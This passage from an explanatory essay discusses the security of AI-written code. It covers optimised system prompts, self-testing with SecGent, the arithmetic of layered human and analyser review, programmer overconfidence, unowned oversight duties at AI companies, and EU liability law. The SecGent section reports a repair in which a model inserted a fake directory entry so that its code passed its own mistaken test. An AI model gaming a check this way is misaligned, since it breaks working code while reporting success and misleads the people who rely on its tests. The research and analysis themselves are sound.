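*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a system prompt can help when a program writes it systematically. The pipeline first uses a language model to turn entries from MITRE's list of weaknesses into ordinary coding requests that don't mention attacks. It then keeps the requests that lead the model under test to write code that the static analyser Semgrep flags.

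It then produces more requests like these by taking a random walk. At each step, a language model rephrases the current request $x$ as a new request $x'$, and the program accepts the new one with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(x')}{p_{\text{fail}}(x)}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the estimated share of answers that Semgrep flags. The program always accepts a rephrasing that draws out more flaws, and accepts one that halves the failure rate half of the time. The walk therefore visits many different requests but spends most of its time on those that cause trouble. Finally, an optimiser runs the model on these requests, shows GPT-5.4 the lines that Semgrep flagged, and has it improve the system prompt. It repeats this several times.

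Without an optimised prompt, the leading models wrote code with a flagged flaw 23% of the time on average, even though the request asked for secure code and described the relevant weakness. The optimised prompts cut the rate of flagged flaws by up to 48%, depending on the model, and had little effect on how often programs passed their unit tests. A 48% cut would take a model from 23% to about 12%.

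The prompts helped with almost every type of weakness, but not with missing authentication, where a program lets people use a sensitive function without logging in. Einstein and colleagues suspect that deciding who must log in is a design question that can't be settled by looking at a single file. The test of information, authority and feedback gives the same explanation, since a general-purpose prompt can't include a particular project's access rules, although the project's team could add them. Code injection didn't improve either, possibly because the optimised prompts put too much emphasis on passing tests.

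These results have a familiar weakness because Semgrep both guided the optimisation and graded the outcome. All the tasks were also in Python, and the model had only one turn to write each program. The improvement carried over to 203 tasks from real sessions with coding agents, which the optimiser had not used. On those tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests and had no Semgrep alerts rose by up to 13.5%.

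The researchers also ran Semgrep on the generated code and had the model rewrite it until the alerts stopped. Thirty rewrites with the ordinary prompts achieved less than a few with the optimised prompt. A good system prompt and an analyser therefore work well together, at least for flaws that the analyser can detect.

### Tests that a model writes for its own code

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* provides evidence about the reviewing model. Its method, SecGent, finds the five entries on MITRE's list that seem most relevant to a request. The model uses them to write one functional test and one security test, then writes the program without seeing the tests. If the program fails a test, the model can try to repair it up to twice. The software keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the previous version failed and still passes any that the previous version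 passed.

These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the 119 tasks in CWEval, whose own tests played no part in the repairs:

| Method | Secure-and-correct rate |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 81.2% |
| A second agent reviews the code for general quality | 87.9% |
| SecGent without repairs | 89.4% |
| SecGent with repairs | 92.1% |

Three-quarters of SecGent's gain came before it ran any tests. The list of relevant weaknesses accounted for most of the gain. Similarly, when Kabanov tested coding agents on SusVibes, threat lists helped more than reviews.

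The repairs mainly fixed code that didn't work. Across five models, 71 repairs made a failing program both secure and correct, and 66 of those programs had previously failed CWEval's functional tests. The general reviewer was also better at making code work than at making it secure. On the four open-weight models, 79% of its programs worked, about the same as SecGent's, but only 62% passed the security tests, compared with 77% of SecGent's. A team that wants a reviewing model to find security flaws should therefore explicitly tell it to look for them and specify which weaknesses to check for.

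A model's own tests can also be wrong. In one task, the model had to write a function that lists the contents of a directory. The generated test required the directory's own name to appear in the list, but the command in question doesn't include it. The original program was secure and correct, but the model's repair added a fake entry to the list, and SecGent kept the change because it passed the generated test. Of the 291 repairs that SecGent kept, 11 broke a program that had been secure and correct.

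### What two checks let through

Suppose that 30% of a model's programs are flawed, that a static analyser misses 40% of the flawed ones, and that a human reviewer misses 50%. Out of 1,000 programs, 300 are flawed, and 120 of those get past the analyser. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the analyser's, 60 of the 120 also get past the reviewer:

$$0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 6\%$$

But the reviewer, working alone, would miss 150 of the 300 flawed programs, and those could include all 120 that the analyser misses. The reviewer would then add nothing, and 12% of all programs would be flawed and accepted. In the best case, the reviewer catches everything the analyser misses, and no flawed program is accepted. The two miss rates alone therefore allow any result from 0% to 12%.

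The analyser and the reviewer will probably miss some of the same flaws, because a flaw that depends on several files is hard for both to find. A company's review process can add to this overlap. In the generic AI company that Carlucci and colleagues analysed, a model screens each change first, and the human reviewers work from its findings instead of examining every change independently. If the model misses a flaw, its report may lead the reviewer to miss it too.

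A reviewer may also become less careful once an analyser is in place. The reviewer in this example would let 15% through without the analyser. If the reviewer stopped looking entirely after the team installed it, the analyser alone would let 12% through, which is still an improvement. But an analyser that missed 90% of flaws, roughly as CodeQL did in one small manual check, would let 27% through on its own, so installing it would have made the site less secure.

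When parts have different duties, every part has to succeed, so the calculation is different. If three parts each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3%, no matter how their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues use a bound of this kind to combine their layers. The bound is useful when failures are rare, but it is uninformative once the failure rates add up to 100% or more.

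### Programmers' confidence in insecure code

The reviewer's 50% miss rate is invented, and measured rates for people reviewing AI-generated code are hard to find. The best-known related experiment studied people writing code with an assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people short security-related tasks, randomly assigning 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

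The tasks included encrypting a message, opening files only from a permitted directory and adding a student to a database. On four of the five tasks in the analysis, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without it. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. This combination is especially bad for dividing responsibility, because people who feel sure of their code have little reason to ask for another check.

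In a sixth task, similar to the welcome function, participants had to write JavaScript code that displays a user's text in the browser window. Perry and colleagues dropped it from the analysis because the wording was too vague and many participants simply opened a pop-up message. But none of those who used the assistant to add the text to the page itself made the text safe first.

People who gave the assistant clear instructions, supplied function declarations or asked it for small helper functions got more secure code. Those who used its earlier output as a new prompt sometimes repeated or magnified a security problem.

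The experiment has limits. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, the group without an assistant was very small, and Codex is now an old model. Results on the only C task were mixed, and an earlier controlled study that used only C had been inconclusive. However, the Copilot experiment with 44 professionals showed that overconfidence is not limited to students. Careless copying also predates AI. Perry and colleagues cite research in which 15.4% of Android apps contained code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and nearly all of those apps had vulnerable snippets.

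By the test of information, authority and feedback, the typical reviewer has authority but gets very little feedback. If a reviewer approves a flawed change and nobody attacks it, the reviewer never learns of the mistake. A team could fix this by occasionally inserting a known flaw into a test change and recording whether the reviewer finds it. The results would also replace the invented 50% with a measured rate. Carlucci and colleagues similarly recommend that AI companies sample the quality of reviews and track how many agent-written changes each reviewer has to handle.

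### Duties without an owner

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for responsibilities that nobody seems to hold. They collected leading AI companies' descriptions of their controls from safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards, and the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53. They then listed 21 control relationships and asked who acts in each one and what feedback they receive.

For four of these, the documents don't say who is responsible:

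- maintaining the rules on which internal resources a model can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents describe day-to-day enforcement in much more detail, including access controls, lists of permitted commands, sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach, and automated tests for security-relevant code. But they leave a similar gap, because they don't identify who writes and updates the rules behind these measures. A code review covers one change at a time, so it may not reveal that a long series of reasonable exceptions has made the rules too weak.

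Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in the public record and that companies may have internal owners for all these duties. They also claim that the documents name somebody who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Their own table weakens this claim, since it lists an executive who can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

An ordinary website can also have duties without an owner. The division of responsibility for the welcome function includes a rule about which fields may contain HTML, an analyser with its own rules, and a content security policy, all of which will gradually become outdated if nobody owns them. The same analysis includes a loss scenario called "diffusion of responsibility", in which a controller pays less attention because it assumes that another will deal with the problem. Adding checks can make this worse unless each has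 an owner.

### Reducing flaws at the source

Critics could say this approach lets model developers off too easily. If customers have to buy scanners, pay reviewers and configure browsers, the developer has less reason to make the model write secure code.

The earlier calculation supports this objection. Halving the share of flawed programs from 30% to 15% halves the share that gets through, from 6% to 3% if the misses are independent and from 12% to 6% if they coincide. A team could instead add a reviewing model that misses half of the flaws. This would also reduce 6% to 3% if its misses were independent of the others, but the share that gets through would stay at 12% if it missed the same flaws as the analyser.

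A better model also protects people who have no reviewer or analyser, including many who build software without reading the code. Some improvements are cheap. Einstein and colleagues put the average cost of optimising a system prompt at $150, although the token count and price they give would come to $750. Either amount is small for a developer that can give the prompt to every customer.

However, the calculation assumes that the remaining flaws are as easy to catch as before. Suppose the developer trains the model against the same analyser that the customer uses, and the training removes exactly the flaws that this analyser detects. The share of flawed programs falls from 30% to 12%, but the analyser now catches none of them. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the analyser's, the reviewer still accepts half of these programs. The customer then has fewer programs to rewrite, but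 6% of all programs are still both flawed and accepted, the same share as before the training.

The objection is easier to answer if we treat the model and its developer as separate controllers. A developer can test a model on millions of requests, change its training or default settings, and measure the effect. It therefore has the information, authority and feedback to take responsibility for how often the model's code contains well-known flaws, such as debug mode left on in a web application. Developers could start by publishing security scores for each new model. But they can't take responsibility for a caller that a customer adds later.

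Therefore, neither layered checks nor a low rate of common flaws is a good reason to neglect the other. The pressure on developers to reduce the rate depends partly on who has to pay when something goes wrong.

### Law and contracts

In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places most of the responsibility on the company that sells the finished product. The Act covers software and connected devices. It requires manufacturers to assess the security risks of their products, to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and to take due care when they use other companies' components. It makes no exception for code that an AI wrote. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

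The new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, determines who compensates people for harm. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a smart thermostat with a companion website, and its coding agent wrote a welcome function for the site that doesn't escape its input. An attacker uses the function to take over a customer's account and turn off the heating in winter, and a frozen pipe bursts and ruins the floor. If a court finds the product defective, the manufacturer must pay for the floor. Neither the attacker's involvement nor a clause in the customer's contract reduces what the manufacturer owes.

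The result is different if the same function runs on an ordinary website and an attacker only steals passwords. A website that doesn't support a product's functions is outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The Product Liability Directive covers the destruction or corruption of personal files, but customers can't claim for a loss of privacy alone. They would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, which make the site's operator responsible for keeping personal data secure.

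The assistant's vendor might also be liable, but this is less clear. The Directive lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the manufacturer of the whole product. But its introductory text treats "mere source code" as information, not a product, so a vendor could argue that a generated function isn't a component. The Directive is too new for courts to have settled this.

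The thermostat company might still try to recover its costs from the vendor, but the contract will probably make that difficult. GitHub's 2024 terms for Copilot left users with all responsibility for their code, including any suggestions they accepted. OpenAI's 2024 terms for users outside Europe required them to evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate. They also limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

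Vendors have accepted responsibility for a model's output when they had a way to control the risk. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend paying Copilot customers against copyright claims over its suggestions if they use the product's built-in filters. A vendor could make a similar promise for a short list of security flaws, such as SQL injection, in code that passes a named analyser. It would then have to pay for the listed flaws the analyser missed, which would give it a reason to make the model produce fewer of them.
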